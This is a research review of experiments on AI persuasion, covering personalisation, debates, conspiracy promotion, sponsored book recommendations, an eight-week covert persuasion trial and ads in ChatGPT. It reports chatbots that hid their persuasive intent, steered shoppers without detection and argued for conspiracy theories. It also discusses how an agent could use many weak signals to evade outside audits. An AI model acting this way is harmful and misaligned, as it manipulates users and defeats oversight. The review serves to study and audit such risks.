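Without a profile, GPT-4 raised the odds by 21.9%, which could be due to chance. Adding the profile raised GPT-4's odds by about another 49% (1.812 / 1.219 = 1.49). In the same illustration, 55% of participants would reach the chosen level after debating GPT-4 if it had no profile, and 64% if it had one.

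A gain of 9 percentage points would still be large, but the evidence for it is weak, because it comes from two groups of 150 debates and the difference between them is only just statistically significant (P = 0.04). On the topics where people held the strongest opinions, GPT-4 with a profile had no statistically significant advantage over a human opponent. People who were given their opponent's profile did no better than people without one, so if the profile helped GPT-4, the model used it in a way the human debaters didn't.

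It isn't clear what GPT-4 did differently when it had a person's profile. Salvi and colleagues measured features such as analytical language, emotional tone and readability, and found nearly the same distributions with and without profiles. GPT-4 may have used the profiles to choose its arguments, which those measures would not detect.

There was also no consensus behind this result. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined 12 estimates of how AI and human persuaders compare. Only one involved personalisation, and it came from these same debates.

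### Personalisation compared with other ways to persuade

The largest test so far is *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025). In three experiments, 76,977 British adults talked with one of 19 language models, which tried to persuade them on one of 707 political issues. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after, and the researchers compared their answers with those of a control group.

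Hackenburg and colleagues gave the models personal information in three ways. The simplest was to include the participant's starting opinion and written explanation of it in the model's instructions. They also trained some models on earlier conversations labelled with these details and nine facts about the person, such as age and party.

The third way used a reward model, a second AI system that predicts how much a reply will change somebody's mind. The researchers trained it on other people's conversations and how far those people's beliefs had moved. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one predicted to change the participant's mind most. In the personalised version, the reward model also used the participant's details.

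Personalisation added an average of 0.43 points across the three methods (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64) to a baseline effect of 8.5 points. No method added more than 1 point. The table compares this effect with those of other changes.

| Change | Added effect, in points |
|---|---|
| Personalisation | 0.43 |
| Ten times as much computation in the model's initial training | 1.59 |
| Instructing the model to use facts and evidence | 2.29 |
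| Choosing replies with a reward model, open models | 2.32 |
| Choosing replies with a reward model, leading commercial models | 0.63 |
| Conversation instead of a 200-word message, GPT-4o | 2.94 |
| March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of August 2024 version | 3.50 |

The two versions of GPT-4o were about the same size, so Hackenburg and colleagues attribute the 3.50-point difference between them to post-training, the training that shapes a model's behaviour after it has learned from text. OpenAI's update added about eight times as much persuasive effect as personal information did.

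The most persuasive models had high information density, meaning they made many checkable claims per conversation. Each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion, and density accounted for 44% of the variation in effects between conditions. Telling the model to use facts worked better than telling it to use strategies from psychology such as moral reframing, which appeals to the listener's own moral values. Moral reframing did worse than simply telling the model to be as persuasive as it could.

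The extra facts were often wrong. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The inaccuracy doesn't seem to have helped, since telling a model to make things up didn't make it more persuasive.

Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated that combining the most persuasive model, instructions, training and personalisation moved opinion by 15.9 points, and by 26.1 among people who initially disagreed. For GPT-4o in the first experiment, about 40% of the immediate effect remained after a month. An operator who wants to persuade the commuter would apparently do better to give her a chatbot that presents many facts about traffic than to study her personality.

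The paper concludes that people differ little in which messages work on them. The data are consistent with this but don't establish it, because the gain from tailoring could also be small if people differed a lot and the models identified those differences badly. In the worked example, an app that was right 75% of the time gained nothing, although half a point was available. Even without a profile, the models had information about each participant from their typed replies. The 0.43 points are therefore the gain from giving a profile to a persuader that can already respond to objections.

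Still, the personalised reward model was trained on tens of thousands of conversations, and participants had explained their opinions in their own words. If people's differences were large and easy to learn, this data should have produced a gain of more than 1 point.

### Donation appeals, product advertisements and replies to abuse

Studies of other kinds of content have had similarly mixed results. Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026), in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, tested social media posts asking for donations to cancer charities. They sorted participants into 24 groups by age, gender, politics and religiosity. Each participant saw six posts, some written by people and some by GPT-4.5, and divided a 10-cent bonus between themselves and the six charities. Some posts were tailored to the participant's group, some were generic, and some were tailored to a very different group. For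 example, an older, religious, conservative man might see an appeal written for a young, secular, liberal woman.

In the first experiment, with 658 people, tailored posts raised no more than generic ones, but wrongly tailored posts raised less. In the second, with 642 people, tailored posts raised an average of 13.7% of the 10-cent bonus, compared with 11.1% for generic posts and 11.0% for wrongly tailored ones. The difference between tailored and generic posts was statistically significant but was only about a quarter of a cent. Because donations to all the posts came from the same bonus, tailoring may have moved money between charities without increasing the total.

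Both experiments used the same AI-written posts but different human writers. In the first, students trained in behavioural science wrote for assigned groups, and in the second, ordinary Americans wrote tailored posts for people like themselves. That may be why tailoring did better the second time, although the results don't show a clear difference between human and AI writers in how much tailoring helped.

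Wrong tailoring especially lowered the rated persuasiveness of GPT-4.5's posts. In the second experiment, participants rated its tailored posts at 4.93 out of 7, its generic ones at 4.94 and its wrongly tailored ones at 4.55.

*LLM-Generated Ads* (Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a language model can tailor advertisements as well as people can. In the first study, 400 participants saw advertisements matched to openness or neuroticism, and they preferred the AI's version 51.1% of the time, which is indistinguishable from a tie. In the second, 800 participants saw advertisements that used general appeals, such as citing an authority or saying that a product is popular, and they preferred the AI's version 59.1% of the time. Neither study compared tailored advertisements with generic ones, so they can't show whether tailoring worked. But they suggest that the AI's advantage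 over human writers lay in general appeals and not in tailoring.

Counterspeech (replies that challenge abusive comments) can draw on more information about the recipient, because the abusive user's earlier posts are public. Cima, Miaschi and colleagues (2026), in *Contextualized Counterspeech Can Be More Persuasive Than Generic Counterspeech*, had a language model write replies to comments in political communities on Reddit. They tried 36 configurations with different combinations of the preceding conversation, ten of the user's earlier comments, a summary of the user's style and interests, and extra training for the model.

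Replies based on simple combinations of the conversation and the user's earlier comments seemed more persuasive than generic ones. Several other configurations made replies worse. The judges were recruited online and weren't the abusive users themselves, so the ratings don't show whether the replies would have stopped anybody from posting abuse. Cima and colleagues also cite a field experiment by Bär and colleagues in which replies written to fit the hateful post increased toxicity, while a generic warning reduced later hateful posts.

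### Adapting to heart rate and pupil size

A profile describes what the commuter is usually like, but an agent could also respond to how she feels from moment to moment. *Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu et al., 2026) tested this with 24 people wearing a virtual reality headset with built-in sensors. Each participant had four spoken conversations with GPT-4 Turbo, which argued against an opinion the participant held. In two of them, the chatbot received measures of how much the person's heart rate and pupil size had varied during the latest turn.

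In the first two conversations, before participants learned about the sensing, they rated the chatbot's persuasiveness 3.75 out of 7 when it had the signals and 2.33 when it didn't. Over all four conversations, their opinions moved 0.57 points further towards the chatbot's position on a seven-point scale when it had the signals. Opinions moved at least one point in 25 of 47 conversations with the signals and in 12 of 46 without.

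These effects are large compared with the gains from profiles, but the experiment can't show that reading the person's body produced them. The chatbot got instructions to infer the person's emotional state and choose a suitable tone only when it also got the signals. It also asked fewer questions when it had the signals. A chatbot with the same instructions and no sensors might have been equally persuasive.

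In a preliminary test, Wei and colleagues did separate the effect of the signals from that of the instructions. Judges saw signs of adaptation to emotion in 99.6% of comparisons when the chatbot had both signals and instructions, but in only 15.1% when it had instructions alone. So the signals affected what the chatbot wrote, but it may not have read them correctly, since a racing heart can come from anger, interest or an uncomfortable headset. Researchers could check whether accurate signals matter by giving the chatbot another participant's signals, much as Hackenburg and Margetts used wrong profiles. If it were just as persuasive, the person's own signals would have added nothing to its persuasiveness.

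### Why the results conflict

Much of the disagreement comes from what researchers compared the tailored message with.

| Experiment | Tailored message compared with | Outcome | Did tailoring help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matz and colleagues, first two experiments | Wrongly matched advertisement | Purchases and installs | Yes |
| Jacobs-Harukawa | Random advertisement | Views of Biden | Yes, among unaligned people who hadn't voted |
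| Tappin and colleagues | Random and best generic advertisements | Policy attitudes | Yes, mainly on one policy |
| Hackenburg and Margetts | Generic message by the same AI | Policy attitudes | No |
| Salvi and colleagues | Same AI without a profile | Agreement after a debate | Yes, with weak evidence |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | Same AI without a profile | Political attitudes | Yes, by 0.43 points |
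| Caffier and colleagues | Generic post | Donations | In one of two experiments |
| Wei and colleagues | Same AI without signals or instructions to use them | Ratings and attitudes | Yes, but not clearly because of the signals |

Tailored messages do better than mismatched or random ones in most comparisons, as expected from the arithmetic. Their results against a good generic message range from a loss to a sizeable gain.

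Chance probably explains some of that range. Suppose opinions have a standard deviation of 25 points and tailoring truly adds half a point. An experiment would need about 39,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that gain. Adjusting for people's earlier answers would reduce the number to about 17,000, if those answers are as consistent as Park and colleagues found over two weeks. An experiment with 150 people in each group could reliably detect only a gain of several points. If the true gain is small, most experiments of that size will find no significant effect, and the few that do will greatly overstate it. Salvi and colleagues' result may be one of these overestimates.

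The effect of tailoring also depends on the topic. In Hackenburg and Margetts's experiment, using correct rather than incorrect facts about the reader made a large difference for messages about NATO and none for messages about digital privacy. Tailoring can help only on topics where different people have different reasons to change their minds. The congestion charge may be one, since a driver might care about cost and a parent about asthma.

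It is less clear how much the kind of profile matters. Kellogg Insight's *Is AI Mastering the Art of Persuasion?* (2026) describes a review by Jacob Teeny and Sandra Matz and says research commonly finds that individualised messages beat generic ones. It adds that demographic facts may be too broad to be very useful, and that values and preferences should work better. But Hackenburg and colleagues' models had people's own explanations of their opinions and still gained less than a point.

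In a conversation, an AI can learn what matters to a person from their replies, which should make a profile less useful. A profile may have been more useful in the debates because Salvi and colleagues limited GPT-4 to one or two sentences in each of three stages. But that can't be the full explanation, because profiles didn't help with Hackenburg and Margetts's one-off messages, where GPT-4 had no replies to learn from.

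Some of the favourable results also rely on ratings of how persuasive a message seems, the shortcut Chen and colleagues object to. Such ratings can miss a real effect. In Caffier and colleagues' second experiment, tailoring GPT-4.5's posts raised donations, although the tailored and generic posts got nearly identical ratings.

### What the persuaders learned from people's responses

In most of these experiments, the persuader relied on general ideas about what appeals to introverts or Republicans, and nobody corrected those ideas using data on who had changed their mind. Tappin and colleagues, Jacobs-Harukawa, and Hackenburg and colleagues improved on this by training models on how other participants had responded to persuasion. The models learned what tends to work on people with certain traits, which corresponds to the population prior that Bagley and Khoshnan's agent starts with.

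The conversational persuaders also responded to the person during the conversation, which makes them closed loops. GPT-4 answered its opponent's arguments, the reward model took the conversation so far into account, and Wei and colleagues' chatbot received new signals at every turn. But none of them estimated how a particular person's opinions change and then used that estimate to choose the next message. The experiments therefore test tailoring to group traits and stated profiles, but not to private languages.

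A direct test would need repeated measurements of the same people. Researchers could show each participant 30 messages on different issues in random order, record the change in opinion after each, and fit a model to the first 20. For the last 10 issues, they could randomly assign each participant the message that model chose, the best generic message, or a message chosen by a model that had learned only from other people. Without the third option, they couldn't tell whether any gain came from using the participant's own responses.

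## AI persuaders in assigned conversations and in everyday use

Nobody appears to have run such a test. But an AI system may not need a private language to be persuasive. Researchers have compared AI persuaders with skilled people, campaign advertisements and search engines. In most of these experiments, they assigned people to talk with the AI about a chosen subject. The effects are much smaller when the conversation isn't assigned.

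### Debaters, canvassers and real donations

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports the hardest contest so far between AI and human persuaders. Participants rated their agreement with one of ten UK policy positions from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a person or an AI that argued for it, without being told which, and then rated it again. The median chat lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with ChatGPT about a non-political topic.

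The human persuaders included 87 top performers from a tournament that began with 1,154 people, and 56 debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. The debaters picked the policies they expected to argue best, spent about eight paid hours on research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The table shows how far each group moved opinion, in points, compared with the control group.

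| Human persuaders | Effect | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top tournament performers | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

As coaching, 43 of the debaters practised against the AI and looked up what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. They did slightly better afterwards, but the improvement could be due to chance. No individual human persuader had an estimated effect as large as the AI's average.

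The AI's advantage seems to come from speed. A debater's typical reply had 54 words and took 95 seconds, while the AI wrote 294 words in under a second. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. Under those limits, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. Across all groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in how far they moved opinion.

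The claims didn't have to be true to persuade people. The number of accurate claims predicted persuasion less well than the total number of claims, and participants suspected honest partners of making things up nearly as often as they suspected dishonest ones.

Hackenburg and colleagues can't tell why more claims persuade more. Each claim may add a little, or a long list may look like a strong case. The third possibility, which matters most for private languages, is that an AI that makes more claims is more likely to include the one that a particular person finds convincing. Suppose exactly one of 40 possible claims would change the commuter's mind about the congestion charge. An AI that makes 37 of them at random will include it 92% of the time, and one that makes 12 will include it 30% of the time. An AI that knew which claim it was would need only that one. If this explanation is right,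 knowing the person adds little in a long conversation but could add a lot when the agent has room for only a sentence or two.

In a final experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI, Claude Opus 4.6, raised 21 pence more per person than a non-political chat. Canvassers from a firm that had spent seven years raising money for the charity raised 7 pence more than the non-political chat. The AI used the same strategy with everyone, giving concrete facts about what a donation achieves.

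Most of these effects faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

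### Candidates and campaign advertisements

Opinions about presidential candidates are harder to change. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) describes an experiment by Hause Lin and colleagues in which more than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with an AI that argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Support for the AI's candidate rose by about 2 to 3 points out of 100, and roughly a third of that increase remained a month later.

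According to Smithsonian Magazine's *Can chatting with an AI bot shift our political beliefs*, Trump supporters moved almost 4 points towards Harris, and Harris supporters moved just over 2 points towards Trump. In Canada and Poland, the average shift was about 10 points. A similar experiment on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs also found a shift of at least 10 points. Kalla and Broockman found that ordinary campaigns also do better on ballot measures.

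Lin's team told the AI to fit its arguments to each participant's stated political preferences, so the results don't show how persuasive it would have been without that information. The participants also knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025).

*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared chatbots with real political advocacy on the same issues. On whether illegal immigrants should be eligible for the lower tuition that state colleges charge residents, a video of 30 to 60 seconds raised support by 13.5 percentage points, and conversations with four models from 2025 raised it by an average of 20.3. On the minimum wage, the chatbots moved opinion by 13.6 points and an advertisement moved it by 5.9. The minimum wage comparison is weaker because the video failed to play and the researchers had to adjust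 a figure from an earlier experiment.

In that earlier experiment, Chen and colleagues measured nearly identical effects for the advertisements and the chatbot, which used Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Claude Sonnet 4, the next version, was the most persuasive of the four models in the later comparison.

The chatbots had more room to argue, since a typical conversation included 614 words from the chatbot. But the video itself moved opinion by 13.5 points, while the presidential advertisements that Coppock and colleagues tested moved voting intentions by 0.7. Part of AI's apparent power in these experiments therefore comes from choosing an issue on which people can still be persuaded.

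A strategy that works for one model may also fail for another. In the 2025 study of 19 models described above, telling a model to use facts and evidence made it more persuasive. Chen and colleagues gave their models the same instruction and found no overall benefit. GPT-4.1 became less persuasive, moving opinion by 12.7 percentage points instead of 17.1.

### Arguing for conspiracy theories

If AI persuades people mainly by giving them information, it might be better at correcting false beliefs than at spreading them. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then discussed it with a chatbot instructed to argue for or against it.

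A version of GPT-4o without its safeguards raised people's belief in a conspiracy theory by 13.6 points out of 100 when it argued for the theory, and lowered it by 12.1 when it argued against. The standard version had similar effects in both directions. People rated the chatbot's arguments as stronger, and their trust in AI rose more, when it promoted the theory than when it argued against it.

Costello and colleagues then told the standard version to use only accurate and truthful arguments. It still lowered belief by 11 points but now raised it by only 4.6. In about 15% of the conversations in which it was supposed to promote the theory, it didn't, and often argued against it. In the others, it still persuaded some people by selecting true facts that pointed to a false conclusion.

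Among newer models, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 followed the instruction to promote conspiracies and raised belief by 16 to 23 points. GPT-5.2 usually argued against the theory instead, which lowered belief by 14 points. A company can therefore train a model to mostly refuse to mislead people in this way, but not every leading company had done so.

The new beliefs were easy to correct. After a second conversation in which a chatbot rebutted the false claims, participants believed the theory less than they had at the start. Conversations promoting a conspiracy theory had little effect on participants' willingness to share posts supporting it, while conversations arguing against it reduced that willingness by 24 percentage points.

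These experiments also provide evidence that some people are easier to persuade than others. Costello and colleagues estimated how much a person's final belief in the theory would differ depending on whether the chatbot argued for or against it. The difference was 17.5 points for the quarter of participants who were hardest to move and 39.1 points for the easiest quarter. People who trusted AI moved further in both directions, and people who used it often moved less. Political identity, age and religiosity made no reliable difference.

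An agent could use this to decide whom to target, but not which argument to use on whom.

### Sponsored products in an assistant's answers

An AI gets a chance to persuade people more easily in shopping than in politics, because the customer asks for a recommendation. *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection* (2024) was an early demonstration, using a GPT-4 shopping assistant. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports a larger test, in which 2,012 regular eBook readers chose a book to receive afterwards. The researchers randomly picked a fifth of the books to be "sponsored", so a participant who ignored all promotion would choose a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

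The table gives the results for a search engine and four versions of a chatbot. The last column shows participants' average accuracy in identifying promoted books. Each participant's accuracy is the share of the books they named as promoted that really were promoted, or zero if they noticed no promotion.

| What the participant used | Chose a sponsored book | Identified promotion correctly |
|---|---|---|
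| Search engine with sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot with sponsored books first, described neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and hide its intent | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Putting a book first or using a chatbot instead of a search engine made little difference to which books participants chose. Their choices did change when the chatbot argued for particular books, and the warning and labels didn't significantly reduce this effect. The chatbot was less persuasive when it hid its intent, but it still got far more people to choose sponsored books than placement alone did.

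The models wrote 67 more words about a sponsored book than about an alternative, and they often added caveats to the alternatives. Readers were more likely to choose a sponsored book when the model added more of these caveats. They were also more likely to do so when the model did more to connect the sponsored books to what they had asked for, which is a simple form of tailoring. But the experiment didn't control when the models used each tactic, so these associations don't prove that the tactics caused the choices.

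After choosing, participants could swap the book for $1. Between 30% and 39% kept it, with no significant difference between the groups. Salvi and colleagues conclude that the chatbot gave people a real interest in the books it promoted. But it did not make them want a book more than the other groups did. The experiment is therefore good evidence that an assistant can change which product people pick, but weaker evidence that it can create desire for one, as Bagley and Khoshnan say advertising does.

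When participants learned which books the experimenters had promoted, the share who kept their book was about 5 percentage points lower in each group that a chatbot had tried to persuade.

An assistant can also get people to spend more. Zac and Gal gave 265 people €15 to buy an item of clothing on Amazon and let them keep the change. People who used a chatbot spent more than those who used ordinary search. The increase was largest, averaging more than €1, with a version of ChatGPT instructed to steer them towards more expensive items. The clothes had no better user ratings, and participants didn't notice the steering.

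People may notice a brand name without recognising it as an advertisement. In *Ads that Talk Back* (2024), at least two thirds of the participants who saw advertisements in a chatbot's answers noticed products or brands, but only 35% of all participants felt able to tell which content was advertising.

Users may have a simple defence against sponsored recommendations. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) tested short requests that a user could add to a question. Across ten open models, the most effective request, which involved asking for a table, cut the rate of sponsored recommendations by a factor of 47. This may work because the assistant then has to describe every option in the same way. The experiment measured what the models recommended, not what people bought.

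### Eight weeks of quiet persuasion

A shopper who asks an assistant for a book gives it a chance to influence the choice, but most people who use a chatbot are not asking about a policy that its owner cares about. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested how far an assistant can move people's opinions when they are not asking about such a policy.

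They built a chatbot service with features like those of commercial ones, including web search and voice, and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. Participants had four weeks to get used to it before the treatment began. The researchers then randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups for eight weeks and paid them for each week they had at least ten conversations.

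For 1,422 people, the assistant quietly argued against their view of universal basic income (UBI), a policy of regular cash payments to everybody. Its instructions told it to look for conversations about subjects such as jobs, money or taxes. It could then add one or two sentences on UBI, at most once per conversation and only where they fitted naturally. Another 1,106 people used the ordinary assistant. The remaining 632 also used the ordinary assistant, then had one conversation at the end with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

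Eight weeks of quiet persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 SD, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36 SD. On a proposal to pay every adult $1,500 a month, these effects correspond to about 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively. The quiet assistant's effect was small and may have been close to zero (95% confidence interval: 0 to 0.069 SD). Surveys during the eight weeks showed no clear growth in its effect.

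Velez and colleagues chose UBI because they thought it would be an easy target. Few Americans have firm opinions about it, and it can come up in conversations about many everyday subjects. They expect smaller effects on more divisive issues.

### Why it had so little effect

Low exposure is part of the explanation. The assistant mentioned UBI in only 3.4% of its conversations, and after five weeks just a third of the group had seen a mention. The researchers then put a story about economics in everybody's daily news digest and suggested economic topics on the home page. By the end, 60% of the group had seen a mention of UBI, but only 44% had seen an argument for the side the researchers had assigned.

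Velez and colleagues estimated the effect on people who encountered the argument by dividing the overall effect by the increase in the share of people who encountered it. Being in the quiet-persuasion group raised that share by 51 percentage points among those who answered the final survey. The estimated effect is 0.068 SD, assuming that the quiet assistant affected only people who encountered the argument.

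Low exposure therefore explains only a roughly twofold difference. Even if everyone had encountered the argument and responded in the same way, the effect would have been less than a fifth as large as that of the open conversation.

The message itself was also weak. The quiet assistant brought up UBI while the person was trying to do something else, and it typically used 54 words on the subject, compared with 212 in the open conversation.

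More exposure didn't seem to increase persuasion. Using conversations from before the treatment, the researchers predicted how many openings each participant would give the assistant. The third of participants with the most predicted openings averaged 1.87 persuasive conversations, compared with 0.78 for the third with the fewest. Yet people with more predicted openings were not persuaded any more. This result is imprecise, though, and the confidence interval allows for an increase of 0.038 SD for each standard deviation of predicted openings, which is larger than the quiet assistant's average effect.

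Timing probably exaggerates the gap as well. Participants answered questions about UBI immediately after the open conversation, but some had last seen the quiet assistant's argument weeks before the final survey. The researchers separately analyzed people who had given the assistant an opening to make its argument within the previous 24 hours. For those who saw the argument, the estimated effect was 0.14 SD, about two fifths of the open conversation's effect. These people weren't a random group, so the comparison is only suggestive.

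In a pilot on the same service, Velez and colleagues measured how quickly such an effect faded. They paid people to discuss social media with the assistant, which secretly argued to half of them that social media is good for mental health. Their attitudes differed by 0.17 SD from those of people whose assistant gave a balanced account. The difference fell to 0.10 SD after three weeks and was no longer detectable after nine. If the effect of the open conversation about UBI faded at the same rate, it would be about 0.2 SD after three weeks, which is about six times 0.034 SD instead of ten times. The researchers had planned a later survey that could have measured this, but cancelled it because the quiet assistant's effect was so small.

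The pilot also shows that secrecy alone doesn't make persuasion fail. The assistant hid its aim in both experiments, but in the pilot the researchers made sure that people discussed the subject.

In everyday use, people rarely bring up politics with a chatbot. On this service, immigration came up in 0.3% of conversations and abortion in 0.04%. Velez and colleagues cite an analysis by Anthropic, which found that about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude in late September 2026 were about elections or voting. Only about one in 10,000 included a request for a voting recommendation.

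### What users noticed

Participants noticed a difference, even though the assistant was so restrained. People with the quiet assistant rated it 0.13 SD higher on "trying to persuade" them and 0.12 SD higher on seeming biased than people with the ordinary assistant rated theirs. They were also 0.11 SD less willing to recommend the service and to keep using it. They trusted the service just as much as the others and sent about as many messages during the experiment, although the weekly payments may have kept some of them using it.

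The open persuader was much more obvious. People rated it 1.55 SD higher on trying to persuade than a chatbot that discussed an unrelated subject. An operator can seek a larger effect by arguing more often or more forcefully, but its users are then more likely to notice. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) reports that this can also make the chatbot less persuasive, based on conversations in which ChatGPT tried to correct misconceptions about economics.

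Whether people notice persuasion may depend on how well it fits what they are doing. Only 22% of the book buyers whose chatbot tried to persuade them perceived any bias, perhaps because people expect a bookseller to recommend books. An assistant that brings up UBI while somebody is planning a budget may seem stranger. Manipulation of a feed could be even harder to notice, since people don't expect posts to follow from one another. Most participants in Piccardi and colleagues' experiment on X didn't notice the rearranged posts.

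The UBI participants also knew they were in a study and that they might see persuasive information. Ordinary users get no such warning, so they may be less alert to persuasion.

### What the trial leaves untested

The trial is a realistic test of what a company could do by adding one instruction to its chatbot and waiting for users to bring up the right subjects, but it is a poor test of Bagley and Khoshnan's agent. The assistant's instructions used each person's view of UBI only to decide which side to argue. The assistant kept the same instruction for eight weeks and didn't learn which arguments moved each user. The researchers asked about UBI every week but didn't use the answers to choose what the assistant would say next.

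A learning agent would have had very little to learn from. The agent in the earlier example needed 10 to 14 answers to identify the commuter's type. The quiet assistant averaged 1.2 persuasive conversations with each person in eight weeks, and at that rate it would take more than a year to get ten answers.

But such an agent might also have had more to gain. The quiet assistant had only a sentence or two each time, so it couldn't try every argument. An agent that already knew which argument suited each user could have used those sentences better. It might have learned this from other people, or from conversations on other subjects.

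A company could also go further without a private language, by training the model itself to persuade or by giving it biased sources to search. Velez and colleagues acknowledge that their trial may understate what a determined company could achieve.

An agent that controls a feed can raise a topic without waiting for the person to mention it. The news app can show the commuter a story about the congestion charge whether or not she has asked about traffic. In the trial, the share of people who had seen UBI mentioned rose from a third to 60% in the three weeks after the researchers added the digest story and the suggested topics. They estimate that reaching 60% without those changes would have taken 11 more weeks.

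Feeds have limits too, since the commuter can scroll past the story and can't get a reply to her objections. But if she reads it, she gives it more attention than she would give two sentences in a conversation about something else.

An agent could also combine the two by having the app show her an article about the charge and invite her to discuss it with an assistant. This would turn a quiet attempt to persuade her into something closer to an open conversation. The trial's suggested topics invited discussion only in a general way, and the assistant still had to keep its argument to a sentence or two.

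### Could an outside audit catch it?

Velez and colleagues argue that covert persuasion has to appear in what a chatbot writes, so independent auditors could find it. The auditors would repeatedly send the chatbot the same questions and check whether its answers became more political or favoured one side.

A crude campaign should be easy to detect. Suppose an ordinary assistant brings up UBI in 0.5% of everyday conversations, and a secret instruction raises that to 3.4%, the rate in the trial. An auditor who replayed everyday opening messages would need about 350 conversations with each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. They would need fewer if they asked about jobs and taxes. But they would also need a record of how the assistant answered before the change, or a similar assistant to compare it with.

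The auditor would also have to pose as the right kind of user. In the trial, the assistant argued for UBI with opponents and against it with supporters, so its answers could look balanced when averaged over all users.

An agent could try to get around such audits by using many weak signals, as Bagley and Khoshnan suggest. Each of the commuter's articles might be accurate and only slightly more favourable to the charge than a typical article, so no single article would look suspicious or give fact-checkers anything to correct.

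Whether this works depends on how many articles the auditor can pool. Suppose the agent shifts the articles' average slant by a tenth of its usual standard deviation. To have an 80% chance of detecting the shift, an auditor would need roughly 1,600 articles from the app and as many from an unbiased comparison. The auditor can collect the app's articles from many accounts in a day if the app favours the charge for all its readers. But if it steers each reader differently, they must all come from the commuter's feed, which would take more than five months at ten articles a day. The vote might be over by then.

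Knowledge of individuals could therefore help an agent avoid detection even if it made the agent only slightly more persuasive. This advantage disappears if the agent steers everybody towards the same goal and the auditor can measure how far each article favours that goal. The advantage would be greatest if the articles that persuade one reader look neutral or even unfavourable to another.

Weak signals also limit how much the agent can influence a person. In the trial, two sentences at a time, about once in eight weeks, barely changed anybody's views, and some participants still sensed a bias. An agent would need to send many more signals through channels it controls, and their effects would have to add up. The trial had too few persuasive conversations per person to test whether they do.

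AI may also help auditors. Zac and Gal found that a neutral language model could recognise manipulative framing in shopping advice with moderate accuracy. Selection is harder to catch because an auditor would need to know which articles the app could have shown the commuter but didn't, and only the operator has those records.

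## Documented uses in advertising and influence campaigns, and the law

Several companies already choose which advertisements to show people based on what they type to chat assistants. Political organisations have also tried to profile people and adapt messages to them, but much of what is known about those attempts comes from the claims of the companies selling these services.

### Advertisements beside the answer

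Google extended advertising to its AI-written search summaries on desktop computers in May 2025, according to *Just Ask for a Table*, and OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in February 2026. Microsoft Copilot also showed advertisements by early December, while Google's Gemini app, Claude and Perplexity did not, according to *Which AI Chatbots Show Ads?* (Zoltan, 2026).

OpenAI has described its system in the most detail. Adults on the Free plan and the low-cost Go plan may see a labelled advertisement below an answer. OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) says the company chooses the advertisement based on the topic of the conversation, the person's past chats and their past reactions to advertisements. OpenAI keeps advertisements away from conversations about health or politics, so the commuter shouldn't see one when she asks about the congestion charge, but she might when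 she asks about electric cars. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) reports that the programme reaches 89 countries and brings in revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year.

The system searches for advertisements close in meaning to the conversation, and a specially trained language model reads the chat and proposes others. An auction then picks the winner. OpenAI's advertiser guide, *Ads in ChatGPT*, describes it as relevance-weighted and second-price. If relevance means the chance of a click, the system weighs bids much as Meta's does. For example, if a car dealer bids $4 per click and its ad has a 1% chance of being clicked, showing the ad is worth 4 cents. If showing a bank's ad is worth 2.5 cents, the dealer wins but pays only enough to match the bank, which is $2.50 per click.

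Advertisers on ChatGPT can describe in words the conversations they want their ads to appear beside. They can also upload lists of email addresses or phone numbers, as Cox (2026) found in *How ChatGPT Targets Ads To You Based On Your Prompts* after the news site 404 Media bought two test ads. A list must match at least 25,000 users before OpenAI lets an advertiser target it, which makes it hard to single out one person. If users decline personalisation, OpenAI still chooses ads using the current topic and limited details such as general location and device type, according to Help Net Security's *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about*.

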